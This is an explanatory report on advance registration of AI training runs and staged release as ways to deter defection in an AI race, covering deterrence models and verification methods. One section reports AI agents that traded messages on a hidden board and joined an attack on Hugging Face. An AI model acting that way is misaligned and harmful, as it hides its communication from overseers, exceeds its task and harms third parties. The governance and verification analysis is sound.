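# Advance registration of large AI training runs and staged release as deterrents to defection in an AI race

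## What are training-run registration and staged deployment, and whom are they meant to restrain?

Training-run registration and staged deployment are two proposed rules for frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Under registration, a developer gives notice of a large training run before it starts. Under staged deployment, a developer opens a finished model to wider use in steps, with a check between steps. Both rules come up in the debate about an AI race because each party to an agreement to slow down fears that another will quietly defect, that is, break the agreed restraint to gain ground on those who keep it. If a rule makes defection easier to notice or less rewarding, the parties have more reason to agree in the first place.

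### How a frontier model comes about

A current AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, and training searches for good values for them. In pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous body of text, code and images, and the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. This stage produces most of the model's general ability. Post-training then shapes and extends that ability with examples of good answers, human ratings and large sets of practice tasks that software can grade. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model.

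Training a frontier model takes months and many thousands of chips because it requires so much computation. Developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Suppose that a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a plausible size for a frontier model. An advanced AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real run, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. One chip would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or some 40,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would need about 145 days, along with buildings, cooling and more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Registration looks feasible because a developer has to plan a run of this size long ahead, and hiding it takes effort.

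After training ends, the public may wait weeks or months for access to the model. During that time, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and builds safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. The developer's staff start using the model, which is called internal deployment. Outside testers may get access next, then some customers, then everyone. This interval matters in a race because the model can already do useful work, including work on its own successor.

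### Registration, and what it leaves to other rules

A useful registration notice would list the developer, the site, the number of chips, the start date and the total computation planned. Registration rules normally apply only to training runs above a compute threshold, an amount of computation that ordinary research does not reach.

A developer registers a training run by notifying an authority, whereas a licence would require the authority's permission, which it could refuse. Recent proposals mix the two. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally. That duty would begin at about the same time as registration. The law would also let regulators block training runs, internal uses and releases that carry an unacceptable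 risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A power to block is much closer to licensing than to registration.

A pause requires the developer to stop work, whereas a registered run may go ahead at full speed. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers a pause. A registry could support such a scheme by letting the other parties know which runs should have stopped. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed going further than a pause, with a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

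Developers may also file a report after training, such as the safety report that accompanies a new model. It can hold far more detail than an advance notice, because by then the developer knows what it has built. But a report filed four months after a run ends comes too late for anyone to inspect the run, while a notice filed a month before the start leaves the whole run open to inspection.

### Staged deployment, and the stage that outsiders do not see

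Staged deployment usually starts with internal use, then extends to selected testers, a limited group of customers, and finally the public. Most public discussion concerns the later stages, where strangers could misuse the model. It is unclear whether those stages restrain a race. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes two often conflated policies, limiting what companies may use to develop models, such as computing power or automated research, and lengthening delays before the public release of models already built. ChinaTalk does not count the delays as pacing because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, made the same distinction in September 2026, suggesting that research was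 unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

A release schedule that begins only when a model leaves the company lets the developer use its best model internally for as long as it likes. To deter defection in a race, staged deployment has to count internal use as a stage and require a check before it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, allows for this by describing time for testing before a company deploys a model or uses it to train a successor. A developer could pass the check for one of these uses and fail the check for the other.

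### One model from notice to general release

This example uses an invented developer, Northgate, and an invented model, Heron, with the figures from the arithmetic above. Pre-training starts on day 0. The dates after day 145 are also invented, and real schedules vary widely.

| Day | What Northgate does | Where a rule acts | What defection would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Gives notice of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | Registration | Northgate files nothing and trains anyway: an undeclared run |
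| 0 to 145 | Pre-trains Heron | Registration: inspectors can compare the run with the notice | Northgate uses 200,000 chips for the same 145 days: a run twice as large as declared |
| 145 to 205 | Post-trains Heron | Registration, if the rule counts post-training | Northgate shifts computation into post-training and leaves it out of the notice |
| 205 | Lets its staff use Heron, partly to write code for the next model | Staged deployment, if internal use counts as a stage | Staff start before the agreed check |
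| 235 | Gives selected outside testers access | Staged deployment | Northgate skips the testers: a missing stage |
| 265 | Opens Heron to a limited group of customers | Staged deployment | Northgate widens access before the testers' findings are in |
| 295 | Releases Heron to everyone | Staged deployment: the last check | Northgate releases without it |

A rival that watches only for public releases learns of Heron on day 295, 325 days later than it would have with a registration notice. By then, Northgate's staff have had Heron's help for 90 days, and the next model may be well under way. Amodei's proposed waiting period, a fixed delay before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors, would apply during those 90 days.

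Some forms of defection are also easier to hide than others. If a developer rushes to general release, its competitors will know within the hour because the release is public. An undeclared training run or early internal use is harder to detect, because the only people who necessarily know about it work for the developer or its data-centre suppliers. These two forms of defection are also the most valuable to a developer trying to win a race. The parties would therefore need verification, in which someone other than the developer checks whether a declaration is true and complete.

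### Three races with different opponents

The term "the AI race" covers at least three contests, and a registration notice that helps in one may do nothing in another.

In the race between companies, developers fear losing customers, staff and their lead to rivals if they slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* gives this as the reason to expect no company to slow by itself. Advance notice of training runs can ease that fear only if rivals learn what the notice contains, either directly or through an inspector they trust. Almost no existing regime sends such notice to competitors. The rules must also bind less cautious developers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes among its tests for any intervention that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers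 and countries. A registry that only conscientious companies fill in would fail that test, because those companies would reveal their plans to rivals without learning anything in return.

Companies also race against their own regulators, who build no models but need time to respond to new ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello, and notes that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Advance registration gives officials some months to hire experts, ask questions or arrange a test. Staged deployment gives them chances to act on what they learn before the public has the model. A company that defects in this race is hiding something from the regulator and may not care what its competitors know. Most existing registration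 rules address this race, so most of the direct evidence concerns it too.

Filing requirements are least able to restrain a race between states. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI. A government afraid of losing such a lead, or hoping to close it, has reason to protect a domestic developer that breaks the rules, and may be running the programme itself. A notice filed in Washington also does not reassure the Chinese government unless the two governments have agreed to exchange notices and have some way to check them. Fist and colleagues therefore ask the US government to speed up work on verification technologies that would allow agreements "between mutually distrustful parties", which suggests that the technologies are not yet ready.

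### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model acts on a computer by itself, on a difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them traded messages and files on a hidden board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the 1,200 ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight, so the harm came at a stage that a schedule for public release would not have covered.

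The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 names, and later counts pass 1,200. The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki has argued for a common ceiling, a capability level that no party may pass until a shared safety condition is met. The statement does not mention Hugging Face. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone.

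The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not call for a stop or a pause, and they do not mention registration or staged release. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found little agreement beyond this request in their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The statement is good evidence that many insiders recognize the competitive trap they are in, but not that any particular remedy would get them out of it.

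Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has begun to speed up the building of AI, and the Hugging Face agents showed a kind of misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he sells a competing product, though he adds that similar, milder incidents have happened at Anthropic. He also answers the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time if AI development slowed down. He agreed with it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

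Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, "does not mean halting model training". He sets out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
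- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The evaluators bear directly on both registration and staged release, although none of these steps is itself a registry or a release schedule. A registry contains whatever the developer chose to write in it. An evaluator with a desk in the building and access to the training systems could compare the entry with the run, and could notice if staff began to use a model too soon. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had much less access. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their scope was limited to a single week of the agents' activity, according to The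 Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt them too. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That month, Diario TI reports, Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement in effect gave public notice of the timing of a frontier training run. But Anthropic did not file it with a registry, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have had to take Anthropic's word for it.

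## When does more frequent checking deter a developer from defecting?

A developer that has promised restraint can weigh what it would gain by cheating before the others notice against what it would lose afterwards. More frequent checks shorten the time it can profit from cheating unnoticed. Whether that is enough to deter it depends on the payoffs, and under some payoffs no schedule of checks makes any difference.

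### The payoffs, and three games they can produce

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer in the schedule above, has one equally strong rival, Southmere, and the two have agreed to slow down. The table shows what each gains per month, in arbitrary units that cover everything it cares about, including its own safety.

| | Southmere restrains | Southmere races |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate restrains | 10 each | Northgate 0, Southmere 16 |
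| Northgate races | Northgate 16, Southmere 0 | 4 each |

If Southmere restrains, Northgate earns 16 by racing and 10 by restraining. If Southmere races, Northgate earns 4 by racing and nothing by restraining. Racing earns more either way, and Southmere faces the same choice, so both race and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by both restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas.

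If racing alone earns only 8, perhaps because a rushed model endangers its own maker, the game changes. Northgate's best choice is now to hold back as long as Southmere does too, though Northgate still does badly if it holds back alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to settle for a hare. With these numbers, Northgate should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that Southmere will. Checking can therefore help even when no penalty is threatened. If an inspection raises Northgate's confidence in Southmere's restraint from one-half to three-quarters, Northgate's best choice changes from racing to holding back.

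If mutual racing in the original table earned each side 12 instead of 4, both developers would rather race together than restrain together, a situation called deadlock. A government that expects great benefits from AI soon and considers the danger small might see the race this way. Accurate inspections would then not deter racing, because neither side would object to learning that the other was racing.

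### How quickly a violation has to come to light

In a prisoner's dilemma, checks deter cheating because of what happens after a violation is discovered. Let each party's monthly payoff be c under mutual restraint, d while it cheats unnoticed, and p once everyone is racing again, with d > c > p. Let L be the detection lag, the time from the start of a violation to its discovery by the other parties. Suppose that after a discovery everyone goes back to racing for good.

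The monthly discount rate r measures how much less Northgate cares about later months than about the present one. It includes the chance that the race ends in a given month, after which Northgate gains nothing more from either restraint or cheating. If r were only that chance, a value of 0.1 would mean that the race had ten months left on average, and a value of 0.3 would mean that it had a little over three.

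The comparison then takes three steps:

- Restraint earns c a month for as long as the race lasts, for a total value of c/r.
- Cheating earns d a month until discovery and p a month from then on, for a total value of [d − (d − p) × exp(−rL)]/r.
- Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when exp(−rL) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left side is 1 when discovery is instant and falls towards 0 as the lag grows. If Northgate cannot predict the lag, the left side becomes the expected value of exp(−rL). The right side is the threshold that checking has to meet, which is what a cheat gains each month before discovery divided by what it loses each month afterwards as a result.

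With the payoffs in the table, c = 10, d = 16 and p = 4, so the threshold is 6/12, or 0.5. A fixed lag of up to 6.9 months meets this threshold at r = 0.1, but the limit falls to 2.3 months at r = 0.3. A rival that watches only for public releases would discover an undeclared Heron run after 295 days, or 9.7 months, which is too late to deter defection at either rate.

Inspectors do not catch every violation the first time they look. Suppose that each inspection has a 50% chance of catching a violation, and that Northgate starts cheating just after an inspection. At r = 0.3, the expected discount factor at the time of detection is 0.59 with monthly inspections and 0.26 with quarterly ones. In the table's units, restraint brings Northgate 10 a month, while cheating brings a discounted average of 8.9 a month under monthly inspections and 12.9 under quarterly ones. Of the two schedules, only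 the monthly one deters cheating.

| Each inspection catches half of violations | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Every two months | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Quarterly | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Every six months | 0.38 | 0.09 |

*Values of 0.5 or more deter.*

At r = 0.3, quarterly inspections would fall short even if they never missed a violation, because they would score only 0.41. More frequent inspections can meet the threshold even if each one often misses violations. A monthly inspection has to catch a violation 35% of the time, and a weekly one only 7% of the time. But this arithmetic treats every inspection as an independent chance to catch the violation. If Northgate runs the training in a building it never declared, repeated visits to a declared data centre will not reveal it.

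A harsher penalty also allows a longer lag. If discovery led to sanctions that cut the violator's earnings to zero, the threshold would drop to 6/16, and the tolerable lag at r = 0.3 would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 months.

The condition also gives sensible answers for the other two games. In the stag hunt, the threshold is negative, so restraint is stable however long discovery takes. In deadlock, the threshold is 1.5, which even instant discovery cannot reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, meeting the threshold makes restraint stable but doesn't ensure that the developers adopt it. If Northgate expects Southmere to race whatever happens, Northgate should still race. Sufficiently frequent checks in effect turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the parties still need some trust to begin cooperating.

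### Breakout time

The chance that the race ends in any given month should grow as developers get closer to finishing, and r grows with it. An inspection schedule that deterred every developer a year ago can therefore stop working even if the payoffs and the inspectors haven't changed. An agreement that fixes quarterly inspections at the outset would deter cheating least near the end of the race, when cheating matters most.

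The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes the others can resume the race on equal terms however late they discover the violation. In reality, the violator may by then have a lead that the others can no longer undo. The time needed to gain such a lead is called breakout time, and the others have to both discover the violation and respond within it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this to a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume improving its models, and monitoring might expose this before the breakout succeeds. The threshold for deterrence is the same ratio of payoffs, but it now applies to the probability of discovery within the breakout time. The threshold is 32% with Gan's payoffs and would be 50% with Northgate's.

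The breakout time shrinks during the pause. In Gan's calibration, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it started after a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power. If discovery took ten months, it would come before a follower that cheated from the first day had caught up, but after one that started a year later had done so.

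When rivals are nearly equal, there is even less time to detect cheating. A follower with as much computation as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were equally capable, the first secret step would put the cheat ahead, and monitoring could deter cheating only if a small lead were not yet decisive. This complicates any plan to slow a race by keeping the competitors close together.

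At a 32% chance of discovery, cheating no longer benefits a developer on average, but 68% of breakouts attempted anyway would succeed. Lowering that success rate to 10% would require monitoring to produce findings about six times as often. A government worried about a reckless or miscalculating rival would want a chance of discovery closer to 90%.

Gan assumes that countries accept monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from the agreement. In the main example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or 14.8 months if the leader needs a month to organise its response. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost means the countries never agree.

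I would not rely on these dates, because Gan states that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The simulation also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader, even though a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still finish first. The direction of the result is more trustworthy because it requires only that computation keeps growing while models stand still. Fast detection is also not enough near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that a developer that learns how close its rival is may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

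### Fast reactions in the laboratory

No one has run an experiment on real AI developers, but economists have tested whether people cooperate more when they can quickly detect a defection and respond to it. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paid pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. Depending on the version, a lone defector earned 14 or 18 points and mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8.

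All the students played for one minute, for the same stakes. Some could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment and saw the other player's switches immediately. Others played eight rounds and learned the other player's choice only at the end of each round. Another group made a single choice for the whole minute. The groups therefore differed only in how quickly players could observe and respond to each other.

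Once behaviour had settled, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous play, 25% in the eight-round game and zero when players chose only once. When mutual defection earned 8 points instead of 4, the rate fell to zero in the eight-round game, but in continuous play it still reached 91% with the smaller temptation to defect and 81% with the larger one.

In follow-up sessions, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into between two and sixty rounds. With two or four rounds, cooperation failed to develop. It then rose almost in a straight line as the rounds grew shorter, and at sixty it came close to the level in continuous play. Their formula for the median share of time spent cooperating is 1 − √2 × d × τ/(10 − p), where τ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the whole game. For Northgate's payoffs, this share would fall to half at a lag of about 13%, or roughly seven weeks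 in a year-long race. A one-minute laboratory game is not a sound basis for planning an inspection regime, but the experiment supports the idea that what matters is the lag relative to the time remaining.

The students had several advantages over AI developers. They saw every move without error, and neither could win the game outright, so there was no breakout. They could also repair cooperation. When a player defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually returned to cooperation 85% of the time. A developer that stops after three months of secret training, however, keeps the model. Cooperation also collapsed in the last few seconds, an example of the last-step problem, which arises in any agreement with a known end.

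### When checks raise false alarms

An inspector who infers a hidden training run from electricity use or chip records will sometimes be wrong. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) analyses partners who receive only imperfect signals of each other's conduct. It compares the effects of making the partners more patient, letting them revise their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information to them sooner. These changes are equivalent when partners observe each other's conduct perfectly. With imperfect signals, more patience still always helps cooperation, but more frequent revision and faster reporting always reduce the possibilities for cooperation if the partners are already patient.

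For example, suppose that a check on an honest developer raises a false alarm 5% of the time, that a check on a cheat raises a true alarm half the time, and that the parties resume racing at the first alarm. An honest developer then has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year if checks are monthly, and a 93% chance if they are weekly. Weekly checks catch cheats sooner, but within a year they also end almost every agreement that nobody has broken.

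The parties could keep the weekly checks but act on them less often. Suppose they review thirteen weekly results each quarter and resume racing only if at least four are alarms. An honest developer then fails 0.3% of these reviews, and one that cheats throughout the quarter fails 95% of them. However, waiting for the quarterly review delays the response to cheating. The quarterly review scores about 0.73 at r = 0.1 and about 0.40 at r = 0.3, compared with the earlier bar of 0.5, so it deters defection early in the race but not close to the finish.

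This also limits where the theorem applies. It concerns patient partners, and developers who expect the race to end within months are not patient. Early in the race, they can gather evidence and act on it slowly. Later, they must either act on less evidence and accept more false alarms, or have found a check that makes fewer mistakes.

### When the prize outweighs the penalty

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the chance of detection in its model of an AI race. Developers need a certain number of rounds to reach the final prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them brings a risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains, and a separate risk of being found out. Skipping precautions differs from breaking a pause, but both speed up one developer and put the others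 at a disadvantage.

Each simulated developer follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy whatever the other developer did last. Han and colleagues let 100 developers imitate the more successful among them and recorded which strategies spread.

The effect of more frequent checking depended on the length of the race. In the short race, the prize after 100 rounds was 10,000, or 100 per round, while the whole market for AI products was worth 4 per round. An unsafe developer moved 1.5 times as fast and, if detected, lost only its income from that round. Unsafe development took over unless the risk of disaster exceeded 78%, although developers as a group were better off being safe once the risk exceeded 33%. The probability of detection affects neither threshold. Losing a share of 4 does not deter a developer that could win 10,000, and the result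 hardly changes if the developer loses that income in every later round too.

In the long version, with a million rounds, the same prize came to a hundredth of a point per round. Developers' payoffs then came mostly from their income in each round, so detection mattered a great deal. With the baseline numbers and no risk of disaster, the payoff formulas imply that safe development beats unsafe development once a violator has about a 50% chance of being caught in each round. But where the risk of disaster was low, strict monitoring in the model suppressed fast work that would have left developers better off on average.

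Detection may still deter defection near the finish, even though it does not in the short race. That result depends mainly on assuming that a detected violator can still win the prize and that a one-round head start is enough to win it. Even developers who copy an unsafe rival in the next round have already lost. In arms control terms, breakout time is shorter than one inspection interval, and the earlier condition would fail for the same reason. In a real agreement, exposure must put the prize at risk, for instance by taking away the computation that the violator needs to finish. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since tested language models in a related race game.

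### Which game do governments think they are playing?

Both the deterrence condition and Gan's model assume a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when that assumption is right. In its model, two states choose between racing towards artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work) and pausing to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which would be ruinous for both states. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad a loss of control would be.

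Four situations follow. The model contains no inspectors, so the right-hand column of the table applies the reasoning above to each of them.

| Situation | What the states do | What checking could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, for their own safety | Little |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to pause; otherwise both race | Reassurance |
| Preemption | Both race | Deterrence, if discovery comes early and the response hurts |
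| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Knowledge of the violation, but perhaps no response to it |

The boundaries between Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony depend heavily on how bad governments think losing control would be. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give Preemption if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony if it is greater. If the uncertainty doubles, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2. Persuading a government that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good could therefore help as much as an inspectorate, because it would change the problem from deterrence to reassurance.

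Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government now gives the danger more weight than the prize. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model's assumptions also favour restraint. Racing together leaves each side's chance of victory unchanged and adds a risk of catastrophe, so both states always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Deadlock, in which checking is pointless, therefore cannot occur. These payoffs do not describe a government that expects large gains from getting superintelligence sooner.

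Even perfect inspection can't deter a laggard that knows the leader is too afraid of catastrophe to resume racing. Gan finds the same problem after replacing the milder risks of the main example with those of the scenario behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only once about six months of safety research have made racing survivable enough for the leader to join. Until then, the leader would need another penalty that it was willing to carry out, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

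## What does advance notice of a training run make it possible to check?

A registration notice gives inspectors claims to check against what they find in a data centre. If Northgate has declared 100,000 chips, an inspector who counts 200,000 has found a violation. Without the notice, the inspector could still count the chips and see that they are in use, but could not tell whether Northgate was keeping its promises.

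### What to put in the notice

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, including before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could disclose before a run begins: dates, planned computation, training data, expected capabilities, monitoring during the run, the computing site and its power supply, security, and the people who will test the model. Inspectors would also want the number and type of chips and a schedule of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

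| Entry in the notice | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Site and owner | Satellite images, grid connections, a visit |
| Number and type of chips | Sales and customs records, serial numbers on a sample of racks |
| Planned computation | Chips × speed × time, and the electricity the site uses |
| Start and end dates | Power readings, records of the jobs on the cluster |
| Training data, in outline | The planned computation, and samples of the data |
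| Expected capabilities | Earlier models of similar size, tests of checkpoints |
| Planned checkpoints | The saved copies and their dates |
| Testers and time allowed | The testers' own account |

Belfield argues that such a notice would take little work to compile, because a developer has to decide nearly everything in it before the run starts anyway. The intended readers are the public and trusted bodies such as the developer's home government. A rival would see only the public part, which would probably leave out the most sensitive entries.

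Some entries in a notice can be checked against each other before anyone visits. Northgate would need about 240,000 chips to finish its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days rather than 145, so a notice that listed 60 days and 100,000 chips could not be right. The amount of data should also fit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a given amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Heron would then have some 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. A notice with only 4 trillion tokens would imply a model ten times larger, which would normally be an inefficient use of computation. Developers can have good reasons to depart from the rule, so a mismatch would justify questions but would not prove that the notice was false.

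Belfield suggests that if duration, computation, data and expected capability are consistent with one another, others can be more confident that each is accurate. I find this too generous, since the same developer supplies all four figures and could understate them together. A reading from the electricity grid, which the developer does not control, is better evidence.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry of finished models. Developers would register a model before public deployment, listing its size, the computation used and test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. An authority that also held the advance notice of the training run could compare the model Northgate planned with the one it registered.

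### Before, during and after the run

In the month between Northgate's notice and the start of training, inspectors can set a baseline by counting the racks, recording serial numbers, and confirming that the site could complete the declared run in the declared time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and then leave security cameras behind, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres.

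Later power readings can also be compared with the baseline. If each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, Northgate's site needs about 140 megawatts. A steady 280 megawatts would suggest twice as many chips. Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret, because a 5% error in the estimate could hide 5,000 extra chips, which could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 145 days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the strongest models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP and acknowledges that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

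While the run is under way, inspectors can compare its progress with the declared schedule. Northgate should have done a quarter of the computation by day 36. If the halfway checkpoint already exists on that day, the run is going twice as fast as declared. Tests on the checkpoints can show whether Heron's abilities are developing as predicted in the notice, although an unfinished model usually performs worse than it will after post-training.

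At the end, the inspectors compare the chip-hours the site had available with those the declared run should have used. Suppose the site has 120,000 chips and the notice assigns 100,000 of them to Heron. Over 145 days the site has about 417 million chip-hours available, and Heron should use 347 million. The remaining 70 million would be enough for another run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Northgate has to show what it did with them. Scher and Thiergart base their whole case for checking known data centres on this kind of accounting, in which a developer proves its compliance by showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

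These calculations depend on how efficiently the chips work. If Northgate reached 50% utilisation instead of the declared 40%, the same chip-hours would yield 6.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter more than planned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem.

Reconciliation will often turn up discrepancies with innocent explanations, such as a crashed job or a broken meter. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and then a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. The parties could then respond to a false alarm without either ignoring it or resuming the race.

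### Sampling chips and repeating the training

Chip counts and power readings show how much work a site did, but not which model it worked on. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to establish that in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), from which much of the later work on checking training runs descends. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has four parts:

- The firmware, the low-level software built into each AI chip, occasionally records a snapshot of the part of the model then in the chip's memory. Inspectors need only a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot, which reveals nothing about the model but would change if the snapshot did.
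- The developer keeps a training transcript: the data, the settings and the series of checkpoints that led to the final model.
- Inspectors read the records of a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. They then repeat parts of the training, starting from one checkpoint and seeing whether they arrive at the next.
- Authorities track the supply of chips, so that nobody can assemble a large number outside the system.

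Advance notice strengthens the scheme because it lets the developer commit to important details at the start. If Northgate hands over fingerprints of its initial model and settings on day 0, it can't later substitute a different model or settings to fit a more convenient account of the run.

The sample of chips can be small. If 10% of Northgate's chips did undeclared work and recorded it, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one by examining 29 chips at random. If 1% did, they would need to examine 299. The sample size depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total number. A hidden job on 1,000 chips would occupy 1% of Northgate's cluster but 0.1% of a cluster ten times larger, where inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of catching one.

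Repeating the training takes more computation. Suppose that Northgate saves 10,000 checkpoints, one every 21 minutes, and that the inspectors have 1,000 chips of their own. They would need about a day and a half to repeat the work between two consecutive checkpoints, and 29 days to repeat twenty such intervals. If the transcript were false for a tenth of the run, checking twenty random intervals would expose it 88% of the time. The inspectors' chips would have to be in a facility that both sides trusted, because the developer's data and model would pass through it. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

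Some of the components now exist. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have implemented or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The pilot is relevant to testing a model without seeing it, but it did not aim to check how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break current versions, and they list recognising data and code built to fool a partial re-run as a problem that is still open.

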